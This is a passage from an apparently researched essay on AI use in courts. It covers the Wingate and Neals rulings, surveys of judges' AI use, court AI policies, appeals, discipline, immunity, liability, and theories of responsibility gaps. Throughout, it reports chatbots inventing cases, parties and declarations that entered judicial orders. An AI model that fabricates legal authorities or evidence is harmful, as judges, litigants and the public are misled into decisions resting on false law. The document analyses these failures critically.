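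Wingate's defence of the word "clerical" is weaker. He wrote that it meant a failure to confirm certain information, rather than an error in the core legal reasoning or the final judgment. That definition fits a misspelled name but not four declarations from people unconnected to the case, because sworn statements are part of the evidence a court uses to decide whether to block a law.

Grassley thanked both judges for answering but rejected the idea that a staff member's mistake excuses a judge. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he compared them to a lawyer who blames a paralegal for a bad brief. The comparison seems right, because an intern who used the chatbot would not ordinarily have the authority to issue the ruling. An intern who breaks a clear rule deserves some blame, but there is a risk that the most junior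 person becomes a moral crumple zone, taking blame that belongs to everyone who should have read the draft.

Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and a judge may impose sanctions if it falls short. *A Code of Artificial Conduct*, a law review article on New York's court policy, describes a lawyer who used AI in a brief opposing sanctions. The court held that the lawyer was at fault for failing to review the text, not for using AI, and referred the lawyer for discipline.

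### What happened after the withdrawals

Both judges removed the faulty rulings from public view so that nobody would rely on them. In a footnote to his final opinion, Neals acknowledged that he had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but he did not mention AI there. In Mississippi, the attorney general put the deleted order back on the docket, according to The Washington Times (2025). The judges' worry about confusion was reasonable, especially for people without lawyers, but a large "withdrawn" stamp would have addressed it and let other courts and researchers see what had gone wrong.

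The Mississippi case continued for another year. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that on October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated a later injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law and reassigned the case to another judge. The problems Robinson describes appeared in more than one order and included a case that does not exist. Reassignment protects the parties from further errors by the same chambers, but it delays the case while a new judge learns it.

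An Oklahoma judge has admitted to issuing fictitious AI-generated citations, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

Defence lawyers found the errors in Wingate's and Neals's cases. They had the time, money and a strong motive to check every quotation. A tenant without a lawyer would be much less likely to notice that an eviction ruling cited an invented case, and a routine bail order may contain no citations to check. The known errors therefore probably come disproportionately from disputes between well-resourced parties.

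### How many federal judges use AI

The best available figures come from a survey by researchers at Northwestern University and the New York City Bar Association, released in March 2026. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed 502 judges, drawn at random within each type of court from a population of 1,738, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), only 17% used one weekly and 5.4% (six judges) used one daily.

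With 112 replies, chance alone could move the 61.6% by about nine percentage points in either direction. The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger problem. If none of them used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The true figure is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but it is hard to guess whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, but some who use it may have kept quiet because the survey took place in late 2025, when Wingate and Neals were in the news.

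The survey counted the use of AI built into legal research services, which the judges clearly preferred to general products such as ChatGPT, so it also does not show that most federal judges consult chatbots. These services may search real case law, which should make invented cases less common, but a clerk still has to check that each case supports the point it is cited for.

A judge's survey answer may also leave out AI use by staff. About a third of respondents allowed or encouraged their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. In June 2025 Neals could have truthfully told a researcher that he prohibited staff from using AI, while his intern was using ChatGPT. Judges in the survey also reported that adoption was outpacing training, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the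 bench?* (2026).

### Chatbot drafts and clerks' drafts

American judges have long signed text that other people wrote. Law clerks, often recent graduates, research the law and draft many federal rulings, which the judge edits and adopts. If that is acceptable, it is not obvious why a chatbot's draft should be worse. The legal ethicist Stephen Gillers, in the same news report as Bruce Green, sees no difference in the judge's duty between the two. A judge who cites a case should read it, whether a clerk or an AI tool found it.

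Busy judges probably don't meet that standard in every ruling. With a good clerk, this often causes no problem, because a citation in the clerk's draft is evidence that the clerk found and read the case. A clerk may misread a case but is very unlikely to invent one by accident. A chatbot can produce a perfect-looking citation without anyone having opened the case, so the citation is no longer evidence that anyone did the research.

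This makes spot checks much less reassuring. Suppose a draft has 30 citations, three of them invented, and the judge looks up five at random. The judge has a 57% chance of missing all three, and a 28% chance even after looking up ten. A spot check may be enough for a clerk whose errors are rare and mostly small, but even one invented case can discredit a ruling.

The judge can also ask a clerk why a case matters, and the clerk can describe the case, admit a doubt or go back to the file. A chatbot can generate an explanation, but it may be as false as the citation, and nobody's career depends on whether it is true. The judge picked the clerk, knows the clerk's habits, and can supervise more closely after a mistake.

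The worst arrangement is one in which a clerk passes on text from a chatbot and the judge reviews it as the clerk's own. The judge then looks for a clerk's typical mistakes, such as a weak argument or an overlooked precedent, and assumes the cited cases exist. I think it is therefore more important to tell the judge which passages came from AI than to give the public a general notice that chambers sometimes use it.

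Clerks do not always do better than language models. A tired clerk can misstate a record, and language models have matched or beaten judges on some settled questions of law. A clerk who gives a model the filings and checks every line might produce a better draft than one working alone under pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that several judges and law professors made a similar argument against Neals's ban, saying that courts gain more by embracing the technology.

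Invented cases can also reach a judge from outside the chambers. American judges sometimes ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order. In June 2026, Georgia's Court of Appeals called it "regrettable" that a trial court had signed such an order that cited hallucinated authorities (Berman, 2026, *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*). A chambers rule on AI would not have helped, because this error can occur without anyone in chambers using AI. Berman also reported a case in which a litigant forfeited the claim that the court had relied on fictional cases. Forfeiture usually means that a party raised a point too late, so the person harmed by the error may also lose the chance to complain about it.

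### Which rules give someone a task

Court systems in at least 11 states have AI policies or rules of conduct, according to Route Fifty's *As AI-generated fake content mars legal cases, states want guardrails* (2026). Illinois's policy stresses that judges are responsible for their decisions, whatever technology they use. Neither Wingate nor Neals would have disputed that principle, and it would not have stopped either draft. A rule is more effective when it assigns a task to a particular person and others can see whether that person has done it.

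The federal courts' interim guidance goes a little further. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent it to all judges and staff on July 31, 2025, eleven days after Wingate's first order. The guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. It says users should independently verify everything the software produces and consider whether to disclose their use of it. Under the guidance, both the users and the people who approve the use are accountable for the work.

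That last point is useful because a judge who lets clerks use AI cannot later treat their use of it as a surprise. It helps less in a case like Neals's, where nobody had approved the use of AI. The guidance offers temporary suggestions and leaves each court to consider which tasks to allow. It also provides no obvious way to discover a breach. The Administrative Office told the Senate that it does not systematically track even the cases in which judges act against suspected AI errors in lawyers' filings.

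New York's interim policy on AI gives the court administrator specific responsibilities. It dates from October 10, 2025, according to Joseph Hollander's *Judicial AI Problems*. Court employees may use only AI tools that the court system has vetted and approved, and only after completing a training course, the Queens Daily Eagle reports. If an approved tool proves unsuitable, or the course never mentions invented cases, people know which office to ask. The court can also check who has taken the course.

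An approved list also helps protect confidential material. A clerk who pastes a sealed document into a public chatbot may expose it without leaving any trace in the ruling for opposing lawyers to find. Wingate and Neals both wrote that their staff had entered no confidential information, but outsiders have no evidence beyond these statements. New York's approach offers less protection when a clerk uses a private phone. It may also lead staff to assume that an approved tool gives reliable answers. A state bill would add discipline for judges who issue orders containing fabricated law.

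The Quebec courts' 2026 guidelines bar the use of AI for legal reasoning and for drafting reasons, which leaves those tasks to the judge more clearly than a reminder about responsibility does. The rule is harder to apply to the work that comes before the reasons. Judge Wingate said his clerk used Perplexity to synthesise information from the docket. Someone could say this is neither reasoning nor drafting, but a false summary can still end up in the reasons. A breach would also be hard to detect without an admission or a telltale error, because a chatbot's paragraph can look just like a judge's.

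Neals has put his ban in writing, so staff can no longer claim they hadn't heard the rule, and a breach is easier to prove. But a written ban does little to help him detect a breach, and his intern had already ignored two policies. A strict ban may even make clerks less willing to admit that a passage came from a chatbot. His stronger review process is therefore the more important change, provided that every draft must go through it before reaching the docket.

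Wingate's new procedure is the easiest to check. A second law clerk must review every draft before he sees it, and someone must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. An invented case would have no printout. However, the printouts do not show that anyone read them, and they cover only cases. Most of the errors that MeriTalk listed in the July order concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. Attaching the list of parties, the text of the law and every cited declaration would extend the check to many of these errors. The clerk would have discovered, for example, that four declarations were not in the file.

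## Finding who can be held to account after a wrong decision

A better checking procedure comes too late to help someone already harmed by a wrong ruling. That person may want a reversal, disciplinary action against the judge, compensation or an explanation, and usually has to go to a different body for each.

The options also depend on the kind of mistake. A defendant whom a judge wrongly jails can appeal, but the family of someone killed by a wrongly released defendant usually can't, because they were never parties to the case. In Lamonte Mims's case, appealing his release would have been pointless anyway once there was a victim.

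### Appealing when a chatbot wrote part of the judgment

On 4 June 2025 Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge in Esquel, Chubut province, Argentina, convicted Raúl Payalef of a robbery at a flat and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Payalef's lawyer appealed and challenged the security camera footage, an expert's comparison of that footage with Payalef, and the sentence, but did not mention AI.

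In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled Payalef's conviction and ordered a new trial after the appeal judges themselves discovered that the trial judge, Richeri, had used AI. He had left a chatbot's line in the judgment: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". It appeared just above the passage rejecting the defence lawyer's objections to the footage and the expert, the two most important pieces of evidence against Payalef. Richeri had not disclosed that he used AI or what he had asked it, so neither the parties nor the appeal court could trace his reasoning. The leftover line showed that, at the least, he had not supervised the output properly. The appeal judges admitted that they would never have discovered the AI use without it.

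The widely reported annulment no longer stands. The prosecutors appealed, and on 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed it in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under the province's code, a court may annul a judgment only for a substantial breach of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party. The tribunal held that an appeal court examines the reasons in the judgment, not how the judge arrived at them. Deliberation is secret, so a judge need not list the materials he used. The province's AI guidelines bind judges, but breaking them does not by itself void a judgment. The tribunal sent the case back to a panel of different judges to decide the lawyer's original objections.

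The tribunal had a good reason to be cautious. Nobody records how a judge uses a clerk's memo, so if appeal courts could annul every judgment whose drafting they can't reconstruct, few judgments would stand. But the tribunal also wrote that human control of AI must be real and critical, and must come before the ruling, and its test gives an appellant almost no way to show that this control was missing. Payalef can still argue that the reasons are bad, but if they are good, he has no remedy, even though it's possible that no judge thought about them.

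Giammalva Bonfigli (2026), in *Copiar y pegar* ("Copy and paste"), compares the case with a Colombian one, in which a judge exempted an autistic child from charges for therapy and included his own questions to ChatGPT, with the answers, in the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in 2024, partly because the judge had decided before consulting the chatbot. Giammalva Bonfigli argues that who wrote the text, whether a chatbot or a clerk, matters less than whether anyone can verify that the judge examined it critically. That seems the right standard, but an appeal court can apply it only if chambers keep a record of what the judge checked. The Colombian test relies on the judge's own account of when he consulted the chatbot, and the original Esquel test would mostly catch judges who forget to delete text that shows they used one.

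### Appealing when the cited law does not exist

The use of invented cases is much easier to prove, because anyone can check whether a case exists. In Georgia, a trial judge relied on two fictitious cases from the filings of the husband's lawyer when refusing to reopen a divorce. The state's Court of Appeals vacated the order in 2025, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Well, It Happened*.

The following year, a murder case reached Georgia's Supreme Court after the trial court denied Hannah Payne a new trial in an order that cited fake cases from a prosecutor's work. In May 2026 the Supreme Court vacated that order and told the trial court to write a new one without the fake cases, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Payne's conviction remained in place, and the trial court could deny her request again for better reasons. The Supreme Court also suspended the prosecutor from practising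 before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The judge who had signed the order faced only criticism.

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues for a stricter rule, under which the state's appeal courts would reverse any decision that rests on fabricated authority, whether or not the fabrication made a difference. Mixon's reason is that a higher court cannot review reasoning based on fabricated authority. The "tipsy coachman" is an old legal image for a judge who reaches the right result by the wrong reasoning. Appeal courts often uphold such decisions.

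In one California case, automatic reversal would have rewarded the side that introduced the error. According to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, the losing party, Torres, objected to an order with fake citations, but his own lawyer had drafted it. The court rejected the objection because he had not raised it in time. Georgia's approach in Payne's case seems better because the parties get a decision with real reasons, and the winner keeps the result if real law supports it.

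An appellant who blames a risk score has a harder task, because there is no stray line or missing case to prove that the score mattered. If the judge says that the sentence would have been the same without it, as in *Loomis*, the appeal usually fails. A challenge is also harder when a fault stays hidden for years, as OxRec's did. Dutch law lets a convicted person reopen a final judgment if new facts would probably have led to an acquittal or a conviction under a less serious provision. A somewhat shorter sentence for the same offence is not enough, so most people who received a longer sentence because of OxRec could not reopen their cases even if they could prove that it affected the sentence.

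### Disciplining the judge

Disciplinary bodies can reprimand a judge, and in serious cases suspend or remove one, but they can't change the ruling or compensate the person it harmed. In the United States they usually dismiss complaints that a judge merely got the law wrong, because otherwise any losing party could use discipline as a second appeal.

A New York bill, introduced by State Senator Michelle Hinchey on 16 November 2026, would make an exception for invented law by adding a section to the state's Judiciary Law. The headline of Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is misleading, because judges could still use AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), the bill covers judges who knowingly or recklessly use "material fabricated legal authority" in an official writing. Fabricated authority includes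 sources that don't exist and seriously false descriptions of real ones. It is material if it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights.

The Queens Daily Eagle reports that, under the bill, the State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate, decide how culpable the judge was and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, and choose any sanction. The bill has not become law, and Hinchey plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

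A complainant could easily show that a cited case does not exist, but the judge's state of mind would be harder to prove. A judge who signs an intern's draft without reading it does not knowingly cite a fake case, so the commission would have to decide whether signing it was reckless. It would need to know whether the judge had read the draft, a detail Neals left out of his letter to the Senate. (Neals and Wingate are federal judges, so a New York law would not apply to them.) A judge who had good reason to trust a careful clerk would probably avoid a sanction.

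The bill also doesn't cover invented facts. A misquoted statute like the one in Wingate's order would count if the misquotation was serious enough, but the order's four stray declarations would not, because they are evidence rather than legal authority. Nor would the bill cover a judge who relied on a false risk score. This narrow scope helps protect judges' independence, which would be under much greater threat if a commission could punish them for misjudging evidence.

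In Chubut, discipline is the only remedy still available against Richeri himself. The appeal judges referred his conduct to the Superior Tribunal, which also supervises the province's judges, and Giammalva Bonfigli notes that the referral remained in effect after the reversal. The tribunal called the AI guidelines a duty of office, so it could still find that he broke them, but even a severe sanction would not change Payalef's conviction. Richeri was still a judge in September 2026, when he wrote a letter explaining a sexual abuse judgment to the child victim and attached it to the judgment (Guajardo, 2026, *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso*).

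### Suing the judge

In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada considered a lawsuit by a man named Phillips against a state judge, Parlade, claiming that she "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" in a ruling against him. American judges have absolute immunity from damages for judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lack all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates all of her decision-making has no jurisdiction.

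Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by considering four questions, which she listed in the passage that Reason reproduces:

1. Is the act a normal function of a judge?
2. Did the events occur in the judge's chambers?
3. Did the dispute centre on a case pending before the judge?
4. Did the events arise from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity?

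Navarro reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, that the dispute concerned Phillips's pending case, and that he had not alleged that anything happened outside chambers. Phillips also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro did not have to decide whether Parlade had used AI, because the claim failed even if Parlade had. In the same post, the law professor Eugene Volokh points out that Phillips could still raise the objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint.

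In 1872 the Supreme Court justified judicial immunity on the ground that judges must be free to act on their convictions without fear of personal consequences. In 1967 it added that appeals can correct a judge's errors, and that the threat of lawsuits from dissatisfied litigants would encourage timid decisions. The protection is very wide. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the court held that an Indiana judge was immune even though he had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter without holding a hearing or appointing a lawyer for the girl.

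Phillips's argument is stronger than its quick dismissal suggests. If immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgment, it seems to serve no purpose when the judge exercises none. In 1993 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to deny absolute immunity to a court reporter, because recording proceedings word for word involved no such judgment. But to apply this reasoning to judges, a court would have to question them about how they reached their rulings whenever a losing party alleged that a machine had made the decision. Immunity is meant to prevent such lawsuits.

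Navarro's decision does not bind other courts, but it is a natural application of the existing test. For immunity purposes, it treats the ruling as entirely the judge's own, even while assuming that the judge contributed nothing to it. The law can therefore attribute a ruling fully to a judge when no one exercised judgment in making it and no one has to pay damages.

Staff may also be immune from lawsuits. Several federal appeals courts have given probation officers absolute immunity when they prepare sentencing reports, because they act as an arm of the court. Where courts extend that reasoning to staff who fill in risk forms, someone harmed by a miscount like the one in Mims's case cannot sue the person who made it.

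### Suing the developer: Rodgers v. Christie

New Jersey police arrested Jules Black on 5 April 2017 and charged him with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day without money bail, because, according to the later lawsuit, he had a low PSA score. Three days later he allegedly murdered Christian Rodgers, who was 26.

Rodgers's mother, June, sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the PSA, and Anne Milgram, its former vice president of criminal justice. She also sued Governor Chris Christie and another state official, but those claims ended without a ruling on their merits. Her claim against the foundation relied on New Jersey's Products Liability Act. The Act does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless, but the plaintiff must show that a defect made the product not reasonably fit, suitable or safe, and that the defect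 caused the harm. She argued that the PSA was defective because it left out warning signs such as firearm possession and sex crimes.

In June 2019, Judge Joseph Rodriguez of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* for three reasons. He found that the PSA was not a product and that the First Amendment protects its information and recommendations as speech. He also found that June Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the PSA caused her son's death, because a judge has to consider other information and has "complete discretion" to reject the recommendation.

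In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed on the first point, that the PSA was not a product. Both sides accepted a standard legal definition of a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, or something sufficiently similar, such as electricity. The foundation did not distribute the PSA commercially, which Rodgers had not contested on appeal. The PSA was also a formula, which the court thought was not "remotely" like tangible property. The court added that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise serious free speech concerns. It did not consider causation.

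The decision is limited in scope. The court marked it as non-precedential and was predicting how New Jersey's Supreme Court would read a state law. Because the lack of commercial distribution was one of its two grounds, the court left open whether a company that sells risk software could be liable. Neither court tested an ordinary negligence claim, which would have required June Rodgers to show that the foundation had been careless. She had not disputed that her other claims depended on the product claim. Judge Rodriguez's free speech reasoning would also make a negligence claim difficult.

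His point about causation matters most for judicial AI, because it would apply to almost any tool that advises judges. He wrote that the judge's decision creates an obstacle "in every case". Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor, quoted a similar passage in *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), which repeats that the tool "merely informs" the judge.

This reasoning fits the alleged defect fairly well. Black was arrested on the firearm charge, so the judge could see it and give it the weight that the PSA did not. The reasoning is less suited to a hidden error, because a judge who receives a wrong result from a faulty formula is free to reject it but has no reason to. The trials in Utah and Wisconsin also found that the PSA's advice changed some decisions, so a judge's freedom to refuse the advice does not show that it had no effect. Developers design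 these tools for judges to use and can expect judges to follow them. A fairer rule would depend on whether the judge had a realistic chance to notice the defect.

### The new EU rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Tools already on the market by that date stay under a 1985 directive that left the status of software unclear.

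Under the directive, an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive also weakens the New Jersey argument about causation, because a developer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act contributed to the damage. The developer could still win by showing that the judge would have released the defendant anyway.

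June Rodgers might not have won under these rules either. The directive covers death, but only for products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free product can count as commercial, but it is unclear whether a foundation's gift to the courts would. The directive also does not treat information as a product, and a table of points that a clerk can add up by hand looks more like information than software. A company that sells a court a complex model would find it much harder to argue that its product was noncommercial or only information.

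The directive offers much less to people whom a court wrongly detains. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Time in jail does not by itself count as damage. A detainee who develops diagnosed depression may have a claim, but one who loses a job and a home probably does not. The new rules therefore give developers more reason to fear a wrongful release than a wrongful detention, an imbalance that already affects judges.

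### Claiming against the state

The state usually chose the tool, employed the staff and can afford to pay. Canada's leading case shows that the state can also have a duty to check the tool. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five risk assessment tools used by the federal prison service. Matychuk writes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that their results could affect a prisoner's security classification, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted absences.

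Canadian law requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners is accurate. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled, by seven votes to two, that the service had broken this duty because nobody had shown its risk-assessment tools were accurate for Indigenous people. Ewert, the prisoner who brought the case, did not have to prove that the tools had misjudged him. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

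That greatly helps anyone who lacks access to the data. One of the five tools in Ewert was the Static-99, an earlier version of the STATIC-99R that Dutch probation officers use. The same reasoning would apply to OxRec's Swedish weights. But the duty comes from a Canadian law about prisons, so courts elsewhere would need a similar rule.

The Federal Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2015) describes Ewert's claim as "originally in damages", but this ruling gave him no compensation, only a declaration that the service had broken the law. The Supreme Court rejected his constitutional claims. In practice, the service had to review the tools or stop using them, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018). This mainly protects future prisoners, since the declaration did not reopen any decision already made about Ewert.

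A Spanish family won compensation from the state after a wrong risk rating. In 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, a 26-year-old living near Seville, reported that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén, the software Spanish police use to estimate the risk of further domestic violence, rated that risk as negligible. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judge then refused a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's clean record. About a month later her husband stabbed her to death. In 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears claims against ministries, ordered the state to pay her family €180,000.

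Spanish law made this claim easier than one against a person would have been. A family must show that a public service functioned in a way that caused harm they had no duty to bear, but they need not prove that a particular officer was at fault or show whether the error lay in the questionnaire, the officer's answers or the formula. The judge's refusal did not defeat the claim either, although it might have under Judge Rodriguez's reasoning. The ruling concerned the police's failure to assess and protect her adequately, so it does not establish that the state must pay whenever VioGén gets a prediction wrong, as it will for some women who are attacked despite a correctly calculated low rating.

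American families rarely have this option. In *Martinez v. California* (1980), the parents of a 15-year-old girl sued over her murder by a man paroled five months earlier. California law protected the state and its officials from claims over parole decisions, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection. The usual defence of such laws is that officials who had to pay for every bad release would stop releasing people. This argument is sound when a judgment about risk turns out badly, but weak when officials miscount a jail term, because liability for miscounting would only encourage them to count properly.

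People who were wrongly detained can sometimes get compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. A Dutch court can compensate a suspect for time in pretrial detention if the case ends without a punishment, and nobody has to prove what the software did. The scheme cannot help someone who was convicted but held for too long because of a wrong score.

### Asking for a public inquiry

An inquiry can examine everyone involved at once, including a ministry that was not part of the original case. The injured person does not have to prove anything, but someone in power has to agree to investigate. The Dutch inspectors who read OxRec's code found errors that no individual defendant could have uncovered, but this gave no one a new hearing.

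In Britain's Post Office scandal, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices between 1999 and 2015, using evidence from accounting software called Horizon that reported false shortfalls. Unlike AI that advises judges, Horizon supplied evidence, but it raised a similar problem because the accused could not inspect the system that contradicted them. A later public inquiry could compel witnesses from the Post Office, the government and the software company Fujitsu to testify, but British law forbids such an inquiry to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

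In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the convictions by law, without waiting for hundreds of separate appeals. This is a useful precedent for a fault that affects many cases, but judges had reason to be uneasy about politicians overturning convictions. The law also came after years of campaigning and a popular television drama. People harmed by an obscure risk score are unlikely to get that much attention.

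### How each party can point to another

The table shows whom each party can blame and what has made that defence fail, or could do so.

| Party | Can point to | Where the law has accepted this or offered protection | What can close the escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Staff, the tool, or the appeal court that can correct the error | *Phillips v. Parlade*: no damages, even if AI did everything | Discipline, if the judge was reckless |
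| Lawyer who drafts an order | The judge who signed it | Not accepted in Payne's case | Suspension from practice |
| Developer | The judge's freedom to refuse, or local release policy | *Rodgers v. Christie*, in the trial court | The EU directive, for software supplied commercially |
| Agency that runs the tool | The developer's research, or the judge's final decision | Staff immunity in some American courts | A duty to validate, as in *Ewert* |
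| State | The offender, or the judge | *Martinez v. California* | Compensation without proof of individual fault, as in Spain |

Each of these defences has a reason behind it, but together they can leave a person with nobody to sue successfully, as happened to June Rodgers. She could not appeal the release. The foundation could point to the judge's discretion, and the judge was immune. New Jersey law, like California's, protects the state from claims over the release of prisoners.

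The simplest fix would be to let the injured person claim compensation from the state first when a tool or its operators made a demonstrable error. The state could then recover the money from the supplier if the contract allowed it. Judges would keep their immunity, and the injured person would not have to work out which office made the mistake before being paid.

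## Testing whether a responsibility gap remains

June Rodgers found nobody she could successfully sue, but a judge did decide to release Jules Black, although immunity protects that judge from paying damages. A true responsibility gap would be worse than a failed lawsuit, because nobody could properly answer for the harm even if the law allowed every claim.

The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes a responsibility gap as a case in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. It distinguishes this from two similar problems. In the first, there is a culprit who can't be found, as when someone steps in chewing gum. In the second, several people made mistakes and it is hard to work out each one's share of the blame, as after the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died.

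Most of the court cases so far fail that test. Responsibility for Lamonte Mims's wrong score and for OxRec's errors could be traced to identifiable organisations, but people traced it late or did little about it.

### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained in 1996 why this happens so often with computers. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, later applied them to machine learning.

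Many people contributed to Mims's release. Machine learning adds more contributors, because developers build on models and code that other companies made for general use. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through these parts as a solvable technical problem.

Better tests before launch could have caught OxRec's swapped formulas, but people call such software faults "bugs", as if nobody were responsible for them. That excuse is more plausible for statistical tools, because even a perfectly programmed one misjudges some people. Cooper and colleagues imagine a model that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can treat every missed tumour as expected. A court could likewise treat the jailing of a harmless person as an expected error, even though people chose the tool and decided how many errors to accept.

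People can also use mathematics to blame the computer for a human choice. When ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, Northpointe replied that the tool showed no bias on a different measure of fairness, and that the measures conflict. They do conflict when two groups reoffend at different rates, because an imperfect score that means the same risk in both groups will then generally produce more false alarms in one of them. But somebody still chose which measure the tool should satisfy.

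Ownership without liability means that a company keeps the rights to its software while avoiding responsibility for the harm the software causes. In *Loomis*, Northpointe kept its formula secret, and the judge, who mentioned the result at sentencing, had to justify the sentence. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes scapegoat the human user, as happened after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. A developer who answers every complaint by pointing to the judge's discretion does something similar.

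### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "the responsibility gap" is four problems, and that software that doesn't learn can also cause them.

The classic responsibility gap is a culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. The closest court example is still the hypothetical case of a well-tested random forest that rates a harmless defendant as dangerous.

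In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another. Dutch probation officers faced this gap because they could not see OxRec's weights. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot fulfil their duty to explain themselves to a body that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to a shift of discretion from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this second gap when it asked how COMPAS worked and learned very little.

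An active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people don't recognise their duty to prevent it, or recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act. Both happened with OxRec. For years, nobody below the boards treated checking the tool as their job. Then the boards learned of the errors and kept using the tool for months.

Only the culpability gap meets the strict test, which is whether a gap would remain after a perfect investigation. The others can be closed, because an officer can get access to the weights, a supplier can answer a court's questions, and a board can appoint someone to check the code. Calling these failures "gaps" helps identify what is missing, but it can suggest that nobody had a duty when someone neglected one.

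### A formal definition

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define gaps exactly for people who make choices one after another. Their model has a number of people in a fixed order, a set of options for each, and a rule that says which combinations of choices are acceptable. A person is responsible if two conditions hold:

1. The combination of choices broke the rule.
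2. Given what everyone earlier had chosen, this person had an option that would have satisfied the rule whatever everyone later did.

A procedure has a responsibility gap if nobody is responsible for some possible bad outcome, and it has diffusion if more than one person is. If it has neither, exactly one person is responsible for each bad outcome, as when a single person decides everything.

In many American states, for example, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed that he would live, because the governor might have refused as well. The governor could not spare him once the board had refused. Under the definition, neither is responsible, so there is a responsibility gap.

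The order of choices also affects who is responsible. In another example, a woman and two men each pick a costume for a dance competition, and the organisers disqualify the team unless her colour matches one of theirs. Suppose her colour matches neither. If all three chose at once, nobody is responsible. If she chose first, both men are responsible, because either could have copied her. If she chose last, only she is responsible, because she could have copied either man.

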